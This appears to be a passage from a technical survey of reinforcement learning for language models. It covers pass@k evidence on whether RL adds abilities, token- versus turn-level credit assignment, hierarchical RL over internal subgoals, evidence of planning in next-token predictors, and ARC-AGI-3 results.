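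Even so, the trained model stays close to the base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy they had trained by GRPO on mathematics. The training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. These insertions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

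Forcing the base model to open with the single token "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's pauses for reflection, cut accuracy to 4.5%. Training had apparently taught the model where a pause helps, along with many ordinary changes of wording. The small percentage of inserted tokens is also a little misleading, because each one changes everything the base model writes after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

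### New abilities or better odds?

If training mostly reweights what the model could already write, it may not add any abilities. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the trained model solves them 90% and 0% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the base model 5.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 96% on average and the trained model only 50%.

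DeepSeekMath gave an early hint of this, since training improved the model's majority answer but not its pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then tested the idea on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with several model families. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k$ = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

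Because correct answers at such large $k$ could be lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them. Restoring the trained model's randomness by raising the temperature did not close the gap, and a small KL penalty lowered pass@128. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@$k$ curve, because the teacher supplies solutions that the student would not have found.

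The replies report gains at larger $k$ too:

- *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information. After three rounds it did better with two attempts than the base model with sixteen.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pre-training checkpoints, and both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K improved. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the distribution.
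- ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and others, argues that much longer training reaches problems that extensive sampling from the base model does not, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).

Sixteen or 32 attempts per problem are too few to settle whether training expands the range of problems a model can solve. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model still led the base model by 52% to 43% at 64 attempts, and the lead disappeared only at 256, where both solved about 61%. A mixture of the two models solved 67.5% at 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. Training evidently taught something that helps with problems the trained model could not solve by itself, and improving accuracy does not have to narrow the range of problems solved.

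Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a base model sampled without restrictions would eventually write any solution that fits its length limit. By that standard, no training could add an ability. A practical definition has to limit the number of attempts, and a solution whose probability rises from one in a million to one in two is then effectively new.

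### It depends on the starting model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer. What matters is whether the model can already produce complete solutions within the budget for training, and whether it has the component skills. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, so F followed by G turns 12345 into 53451. Small models learned the operations by supervised training, some saw examples of combinations, and all then had the same GRPO training on sequences of two to four operations. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

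| Supervised training | Pass@1 before and after GRPO | Pass@64 before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, G and 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| F, G and 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce. In the third row, it occasionally succeeded, and training raised both pass@1 and pass@64. Sharpening alone would not have raised pass@64. In the last row, training could add little except reliability, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues describe.

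Another model, Gemma-3-1B, shows that reinforcement learning can start from very few successes. After learning F and G separately, it also solved none of the test problems, but GRPO raised that to 48%. According to the logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Qu also cites an earlier experiment by Yuan and others, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine functions they had seen only separately.

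The first successes are also the bottleneck in theory. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, any algorithm may, in the worst case, need exponentially many scored answers to improve much on the base model. Training on easier problems can sometimes avoid this. If a solution needs two steps that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the model finds it once in a million attempts on average. If training on problems that reward each step separately raises both probabilities to 90%, the model finds the full solution 81% of the time, provided it can still combine the steps.

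The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already reach. This can let the model find solutions that it almost never produced before, but learning seldom gets started on tasks where the model never succeeds. Qu's tasks are artificial, and apart from KARL, the measurements come from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues left open whether training at a much larger scale would produce a model that outperforms the base model at every $k$.

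## What should count as one action?

A coding agent can write more than 100,000 tokens before it receives its only reward, from a test suite. GRPO then gives every token the same advantage, whether it names the right file or closes a bracket. To assign credit more precisely, a developer has to decide what counts as one action. It could be a single token, a whole response, or a turn, which is one of several responses in an exchange. In a task that ends after one response, the turn and the whole response are the same.

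### One response with one reward

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, contrast the two views of a single response, as a token-level decision process and as a contextual bandit. The expected reward is the same either way, because appending a token involves no chance. Without a discount, the basic policy gradient is the same too. At the token level, the gradient multiplies each token's term by the return-to-go. With a single final reward $R$, the return-to-go is $R$ at every position, so

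$$\sum_t R\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;=\; R\,\nabla\sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;=\; R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The left side treats each token as an action, and the right side treats the response as one.

In the India example, the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.7, the probability of "New" times that of "Delhi" after "New". If the answer is one action, raising the probability of "New" by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 to the expected reward, and raising that of "Delhi" by 0.01 adds 0.006. If the answer is two actions, the expected reward after "New" is 0.7 higher than after any other first token, so the same increase for "New" again adds 0.007. The reward for "Delhi" is 1 higher than for its alternatives, but the model reaches that choice only 60% of the time, so the increase for "Delhi" again adds 0.006.

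Whether a token or a whole response counts as one action can still matter in practical algorithms. GRPO clips the ratio of new to old probability for each token separately, while a related algorithm, GSPO, clips the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole response. If one token's probability doubles, the change far exceeds GRPO's usual limit of 20%, but in a response of 1,000 tokens it raises the geometric mean by only 0.07%.

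### When the environment replies

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions in a trajectory were responsible for its reward. It uses the token-level decision process for a single chain of reasoning, but treats a complete response as one action when an agent uses tools or talks to people. In the agent setting, the state includes things the model can't observe, such as the full contents of a database, and the next state depends partly on chance. Credit assignment also has two levels in this setting, because the developer wants to know which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within it.

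The environment's replies don't change the basic gradient, because their probabilities don't depend on the model's weights and so drop out. A sum over turns is still a sum over tokens. But the gradient becomes much harder to estimate from a few samples, because one reward now reflects many commands and replies. According to Zhang, a school mathematics problem takes one turn of 200 to 800 tokens, a simulated shopping trip takes 5 to 20 turns, and a software repair can take 100 turns and 500,000 tokens.

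Learned value estimates can separate each turn's contribution. Suppose a critic puts an agent's chance of success at 50% before its first command and 90% before its second, and the agent then fails. GRPO would make both commands less likely. If each turn's credit is instead the change in estimated value, the first command gets 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and the second gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. These add up to −0.5, the return minus the initial estimate. Part of the +0.4 may come from a lucky reply, but luck averages out over many episodes if the estimates are accurate.

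This division relies entirely on the critic, so PPO usually mixes in what actually happened later:

$$A_n = \delta_n + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{n+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{n+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_n = r_n + \gamma V(s_{n+1}) - V(s_n)$$

Here $\delta_n$ is the change in value at action $n$, including any reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With no discount and $\lambda$ = 0, the first command gets +0.4, as above. At $\lambda$ = 1 it gets 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, because the drop in value at the second command also counts against it.

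The choice of unit matters because $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ apply once per action. Li and colleagues found that $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\lambda$ = 0.9 worked well for turns in Turn-PPO. A change in value ten turns later still counts for 32% of its full weight. With the same settings for tokens, a change 100 tokens later would count for 0.001%, and the final reward would barely affect the early tokens. The token-level version therefore has to keep both settings at 1, which penalizes good early commands for later mistakes.

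Some records don't contain enough information to assign credit, however good the critic. Zhang proves this with an example that amounts to a log of two buttons. A hidden variable determined which button someone pressed, and every press earned a reward. The left button might work in every situation and the right one only in situations where people chose it, or the reverse might be true. Both possibilities produce the same log, but the left button is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Telling them apart would require restoring the environment to the moment before the press and trying the other button, which a live website rarely allows. A model's own trajectories avoid this particular problem, because the model can't base its choice on a variable it doesn't observe.

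### Dividing credit between turns and tokens

Turn-PPO treats the whole history plus the latest input as the state and the complete response as the action. The critic gives one value per turn, at the last token before the model starts to write, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. Clipping also applies to the whole response, so if the policy has moved too far on a turn, the update skips every token in that response.

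Li and colleagues tested Turn-PPO on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO's training collapsed in three of their five task-model combinations, while both token-level and turn-level PPO remained stable. The learned critic therefore made the largest difference. Treating each turn, rather than each token, as one action raised the average reward by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, where GRPO's best average was 0.78. The gain was larger on Sokoban, where the reward rose from 2.90 to 3.74 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

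*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates values at both levels. One critic has two outputs, one for the value before each response and one for the value before each token. The advantage of token $j$ in turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_k^{\text{token}}\right),$$

where $\bar A_k^{\text{token}}$ is the average token advantage in that response and $\alpha$ sets how much the differences between tokens count. Suppose a turn has an advantage of 0.3 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so with $\alpha$ = 1 the tokens end up with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is still 0.3, which means the token estimates can shift credit within the response but can't change its total.

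Subtracting the average seems important. On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success was 72.8% with this formula and 55.0% when the researchers simply added the two advantages. Token credit alone gave 67.4% and turn credit alone 59.8%. But turn credit gave 68.0% when the critic learned only turn values, so learning both kinds of value doesn't always help. The error bars in the main results cover repeated sampling from the same trained model, not repeated training, so some of these differences could be due to chance. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers, which cut the critic's computing time by about 90% and gave higher success rates than the full-depth critic.

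Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, fix the credit for each command before dividing it among tokens. Their method, FACTOR, works as follows:

1. Give each command the change in estimated value, as with the +0.4 and −0.9 above, so that the credits add up to the advantage of the whole trajectory. To train the value estimates, restore two intermediate states and play four short continuations from each.
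2. Let a frozen copy of the model score the command again, this time with the environment's reply in its context. For a command with positive credit, tokens that look more likely in hindsight get a larger share. For one with negative credit, tokens that look less likely get more of the blame.
3. Scale the shares so that they average 1 and are never negative. The copy then can't change a command's total credit or reverse its sign.
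4. Average over the tokens of each command before averaging over commands. Otherwise a command with six tokens would count twice as much as one with three.

Reasoning and formatting tokens keep the advantage of the whole trajectory, so FACTOR divides credit only among the tokens of executable commands.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, FACTOR beat SERL, an earlier method with a similar hindsight step, by 2.2 percentage points on the household tasks of ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop, and 4.2 on the science tasks of ScienceWorld. It did better in all nine comparisons, three separate training runs per environment. Most of the gain came from the credit per command, because removing it lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Removing the division among tokens lowered scores by 1.6 points on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld but made no real difference on ALFWorld. FACTOR needs 3.5 times as many interactions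 with the environment as SERL and an environment that can return to an earlier state.

### Does one unit win?

Neither tokens nor turns perform better in every comparison. The table compares methods that differ mainly in their unit of action. The top two rows give average rewards, and the others give success rates.

| Task and model | Token | Response or turn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.75 | Li and colleagues |
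| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.90 | 3.74 | Li and colleagues |
| Sokoban from images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.4% | 78.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 50.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| AppWorld, Qwen2.5-14B | 35.5% | 24.1% | Hu and colleagues |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-14B | 46.3% | 50.8% | Hu and colleagues |

The last two rows compare GRPO with GSPO on tests of how well a model operates apps and calls functions. Neither algorithm has a critic, so these rows are better evidence about clipping than about value estimates. In the VETTA experiments, Turn-PPO did better than token-level PPO on ALFWorld but slightly worse on WebShop with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

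VETTA had the highest overall success rate on all four of its benchmarks, but often by a small margin. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 95.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO. On WebShop it scored 76.0%, compared with 74.8% for token-level PPO. Chen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 3 across benchmarks. Zhang considers the turn a useful unit in the settings where Li and colleagues tested it, but not a universal one.

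The order of updates may matter as much as the unit. Hu and colleagues' method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as an action and updates the last turn first. It then updates each earlier turn, assuming that the improved later turns will follow. Otherwise, an agent may avoid a good opening because its old policy would have handled the later turns badly, which is also the problem behind predictor-policy incoherence. Averaged over AppWorld and BFCL, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 53.1% of the time with SeeUPO and 42.8% with PPO, the best of the alternatives. Hu and colleagues prove that SeeUPO converges to the best policy, but their proof treats each turn as a separate agent. In practice, all turns share the same weights, so updating an early turn can also change the later ones.

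### Exploring with larger actions

All these methods divide the credit for what the model has already tried. They can't help if it never succeeds, and small actions make success hard to find by chance. An agent that chooses among 4 moves for 20 steps has 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹². If it instead chooses 3 subgoals in order, with 8 options each time, it has only 8³ = 512 possible plans. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of subgoals, since many sequences of moves reach the same ones, and the agent must already know how to reach each one. Still, the agent can easily search 512 plans at random, but not a trillion sequences.

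A pre-trained model favors some moves over others, but it varies them one token at a time. In a text adventure, much of that variation only changes the wording, such as "open the door" to "open door". To try a different plan, the model may have to make several unlikely but compatible choices in a row.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, tried to make the model vary its subgoals instead. They used two tasks in which an agent must step on coloured cells in a particular order. The first takes place on a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells, four walls and four possible moves. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant crosses a 4 × 4 grid with four coloured cells, and each action sets the torques of its eight joints. Stepping on the wrong cell ends the episode,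 and the only reward is 1, given for completing the whole sequence.

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant, both from scratch, to predict an expert's next action and the next observation. The recordings included neither rewards nor the expert's goal. On the grid, the experts always visited the cells in the same four pairs, so each pair served as a subgoal. Each training task consisted of three pairs. The test task had six, and none of its transitions between pairs occurred in training.

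### Subgoals inside a next-action predictor

Although the transformer was trained only to predict the next step, its activations contained information about the current subgoal. A linear classifier predicted the subgoal from these activations with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Its confidence in the correct subgoal grew as the expert made more moves. High confidence was unlikely at the start because paths to different cells can begin with the same moves.

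A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Kobayashi and colleagues also intervened on the activations. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix $U$ that changes the activations $e$ at a middle layer to $e + Ue$. They used the true subgoals as labels and kept the model's own weights fixed. When they switched on the matrices in the right order, the models had a high success rate on the longer test tasks, on the grid and with the ant.

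They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find the subgoals without labels. At each step the metacontroller proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how far this code replaces the previous one:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

The network converts $z_t$ into a matrix that changes the activations as before. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including future steps, and learns codes that help the frozen model predict the expert's actions. A penalty limits how much information the codes can carry, and sending a new code at every step would increase that penalty.

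After training, the switch was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it went to 1 when the expert changed subgoal, even though nothing in the training data marked those moments. This result required keeping the model frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the switch usually went to 1 only once, at the start of the episode.

The codes steer the model, but not very reliably. Inserting the code for a colour partway through an episode raised the ant's chance of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For moves between two colours that never followed each other in training, the code raised the chance of success from 10% to 24%.

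### Reinforcement learning over subgoals

For reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced the part of the metacontroller that needs the future with a policy that uses only past activations. They call the method internal reinforcement learning:

1. The policy chooses a code.
2. The code changes the model's activations, and the model outputs ordinary moves one at a time.
3. The code stays in place until the switch fires, and then the policy chooses another.
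4. At the end of the episode, the reward updates only this policy.

The original model is now part of the environment, and each action is a code that stays in effect for many moves. If the switch works as intended, the policy makes about six decisions in an episode of the grid task, which can last up to 100 moves.

The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the pre-trained model, using an algorithm similar to GRPO. When the model sampled one move at a time, it completed the test tasks about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn anything. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to choose six subgoals from four pairs, so an agent that chose them at random and reached each one reliably would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate on both the grid and the ant tasks. All the alternatives, including CompILE, an earlier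 method for discovering subtasks in recordings, failed to learn within a million episodes.

One of these alternatives shows that exploration was not the only obstacle. It used the same kind of codes but chose a new one at every step. It succeeded fairly often at the start of training, so it had successes to learn from, yet it did not improve. With so many decisions per episode, a single final reward gives little information about any one of them. So longer actions also make it easier to assign credit.

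The evidence comes from small models and from tasks that the researchers built out of subgoals, with one test task per environment. The ant's success rates are also relative to the expert's, and the expert completed only 70% of the test episodes. For these reasons, Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of the advantage, and they suggest reasoning in language models as a next test.

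Such a test would be harder in at least one respect. The original model developed usable subgoals even when the expert sometimes moved at random, but the metacontroller found them more easily when its recordings were closer to optimal play. Web text is much messier than those recordings, and a software project has no equivalent of the coloured cells that showed where one subgoal ended and the next began.

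## Does choosing one token at a time rule out planning?

A language model commits to each token before choosing the next, but this order doesn't determine what it computes before writing each one. The internal subgoals that Kobayashi and colleagues found in next-action predictors suggest that choosing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning.

Suppose a writer always picks an animal first and then adds the article that fits, producing "an elephant" 50% of the time, "a lion" 30% and "a tiger" 20%. A model that predicts this writer perfectly gives "an" and "a" a probability of 0.5 each. After "an" it gives "elephant" a probability of 1, and after "a" it gives "lion" 0.6 and "tiger" 0.4. Sampling from left to right then produces each phrase exactly as often as the writer does, although the writer chooses the noun first. The probability of "an" is correct only because it reflects the nouns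 that could follow.

By the chain rule, any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, including the distribution of texts by a novelist who plans the ending first. So producing one token at a time doesn't imply ignoring later tokens when choosing each one. But the chain rule doesn't guarantee that a particular network can compute these probabilities, or that it will learn to do so in training.

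### A shortcut through a star-shaped graph

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the strongest reason to doubt that training will teach a model to plan. In the paper's task, the model's first prediction is no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan set compounding error aside because, if a model's individual predictions are accurate, a program that checks for mistakes and backtracks could still get a good plan from it.

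The task is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star, with several paths leading away from a central start. A small example has three:

- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 3 → 6 → 0

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (8). The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from the goal. The only edge into 8 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 5, which is next to the start.

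In training with teacher forcing, however, the input at each position includes the recorded path so far. To predict 1, the model already has "7, 5" and only needs to look up the edge that starts at 5. To predict 8, it looks up the edge that starts at 1. Neither prediction requires the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut fails only for the 5, because three edges start at 7.

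A model that has learned the shortcut has a loss of zero on the last two nodes and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 on the first. Training on that remaining loss could in principle lead it to learn the backward search, but the loss gives very little guidance. The search consists of several lookups in a row, and the first node is correct only if every lookup is, so a half-correct method does no better than guessing. If there were ten possible kinds of lookup at each of five steps, training would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works. The model could have learned each lookup separately from the later nodes, but once the shortcut predicts them perfectly, they produce no error to learn from. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut fits that too.

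Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network that isn't a transformer. They trained on up to 200,000 graphs until the models predicted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

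Two changes to the training confirmed the explanation. In the first, the model had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Finding each node then takes a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. In the second, the researchers hid the recorded path behind a repeated placeholder, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. The models usually couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. In the case the researchers examined closely, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal.

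The model trained on reversed paths also writes one node at a time, so autoregressive output can't be the cause of the failure. The failure comes from training on recorded prefixes when the hardest decision comes first. Reinforcement learning might not solve this, because once a model follows every path correctly, its reward depends entirely on the first node, which is the same all-or-nothing signal.

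Later work got around the failure by changing the training signal, which leaves the original diagnosis largely intact. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) attributed the failure partly to how the task is represented, and improved results by training on the same graph with different goals. The *Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and others, 2024) learns to predict both the token after a prefix and the token before a suffix, and it solved star graphs that ordinary transformers could not.

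The effect on ordinary text is harder to judge. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on novels learns to write resolutions that fit the backstory, but not to plan the backstory before it writes the conflict, though they acknowledge that this is hard to test. The star graph is also an extreme case, because the only clue to the correct first node is the full chain of lookups. Even a model that guesses can sometimes succeed if a checker tests its answers. In the three-path example it would need three attempts on average, but if a task had ten such decisions in a row, only one attempt in 59,049 would succeed.

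### Chess without search

Chess programs usually choose a move by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer could learn to play without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years of continuous computation.

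The largest network had 270 million parameters. Given a position and one candidate move, it predicted which of 128 ranges the estimated chance of winning fell into. To play, a program ran the network once for each legal move and chose the move with the highest expected chance. The program never examined the opponent's possible replies.

The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It found the entire solution to 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so memorisation can't explain the result. In a tournament between programs, it finished 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. With a gap that large, the stronger player is expected to win more than 90% of the points.

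The labels came from search, so these results show that a fixed amount of computation can replace a good deal of searching, but not whether the network itself looks ahead. Deeper networks tended to play better, as we would expect if they worked through several steps internally. With the number of parameters held fixed, a 2-layer network solved 54.7% of a smaller set of puzzles, a 4-layer network 40.5%, and a 16-layer network 81.3%, so performance didn't improve consistently with depth.

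Ruoss and colleagues also tested behaviour cloning, which is closer to how a language model is trained. A small network trained to predict Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one trained on the values of all legal moves. Much of the difference came from the amount of data, because each position provides only one best move to learn from but about thirty move values.

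The network can't tell which plan it has begun, because its input doesn't include its own earlier moves. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Both counted as a 100% chance of winning, and it chose the slower line. On the next move it might have switched to another line, and repeated switching can keep it from winning a won game. To prevent this, the researchers consulted Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, when the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. The grandmaster rating therefore includes some help from search in positions that were already won.

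The open-source project Leela Chess Zero trains its networks by reinforcement learning on games they play against themselves. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), its BT4 network plays at grandmaster level with a single pass through 15 layers and no search. More direct evidence of lookahead comes from a study of an older version by Jenner and others (2024). The project's own paper, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), mentions this study. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations on the squares of future moves also strongly affected the network's choice, so it was using that information.

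### Words prepared in advance

Language models can prepare later words in a similar way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Activity associated with "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green".

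Next-token training can teach a network to plan because later positions use results computed at earlier ones, so the loss on the rhyming word also adjusts the computation at the line break. In the star graph, the shortcut removes this training signal because the network can predict later nodes without preparing anything in advance.

A couplet is only a few words long, and finding a rhyme is much easier than organising a software project. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers to compute each token, which limits how much it can prepare inside the network. A computation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform has to be spread over several tokens.

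### Reasoning as action

The star graph becomes easy if the model can write intermediate steps before it answers. It could write the path backwards (8, 1, 5, 7) and then copy it in forward order, and each token would take one lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had to name the first node immediately, and the training answers contained no intermediate steps.

In the token-level decision process, written reasoning is a series of ordinary actions, but the harness doesn't pass these tokens to the environment. In our text adventure, the player would still be standing in front of the closed door after a thousand tokens of reasoning. Only the model's context has changed, and with it the probabilities of the next command:

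$$\Pi(a\mid s)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,z)$$

Here $z$ is a complete piece of reasoning and $a$ is the command that follows. Suppose the prompt includes the note about the alarm on the door, and the model's reasoning mentions the alarm in 80% of samples. The model takes the key 90% of the time when its reasoning mentions the alarm and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The overall probability of taking the key is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Mentioning the alarm earns no reward of its own, but reinforcement learning can make it more likely because it tends to come before a good move.

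Reasoning lets a model consider and reject a plan before anything irreversible happens. Each reasoning token also gives the network another pass through its layers, with the earlier conclusions available as input.

### When does the model settle on a move?

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a choice develops during reasoning. They had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. For 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction immediately.

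Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions. Over the final quarter, it averaged 0.92. The rise was almost the same before the reasoning first mentioned a move as a decision, so the model wasn't just repeating something it had written. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically 49% of the way through. Where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

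About half the reasoning therefore came after the choice was stable. It may still have been useful, since a check that confirms a move leaves the preference unchanged. The earlier text did influence the choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made in the prompt's situation. Adding a single sentence that endorsed the second-choice move changed the preference every time if the eventual move's probability was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it was at least 0.95.

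The "belief-action gap" is the value lost when a move doesn't fit the information inside the network. To estimate it, the researchers trained classifiers on the network's activations to identify the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They then inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each situation. The gap is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded information, minus that of the move the agent made. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after.

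These sizes are rough because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves in unseen situations before reasoning and 45.2% after. The classifiers' accuracy in locating the agent fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. So the moves fitted the decoded information better after reasoning, even though that information was less accurate.

In three examples, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to go that way. At 66 of 161 points where the preferred move changed from a good one to a worse one, the model answered all six questions about its current situation correctly both before and after the change. But the questions came in separate runs, and a model may work out where a wall is when asked without using that fact when it chooses a move. The evidence also comes from one fairly small model on one grid layout.

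### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests planning in games the model has never encountered. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* as abstract, turn-based environments in which an agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. The agent is not told which cells form an object or what counts as winning.

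The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. An agent that tries everything until something works would therefore score poorly.

When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on that harness (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

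The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. Retaining earlier work seems to have mattered more than reasoning at length before each move.

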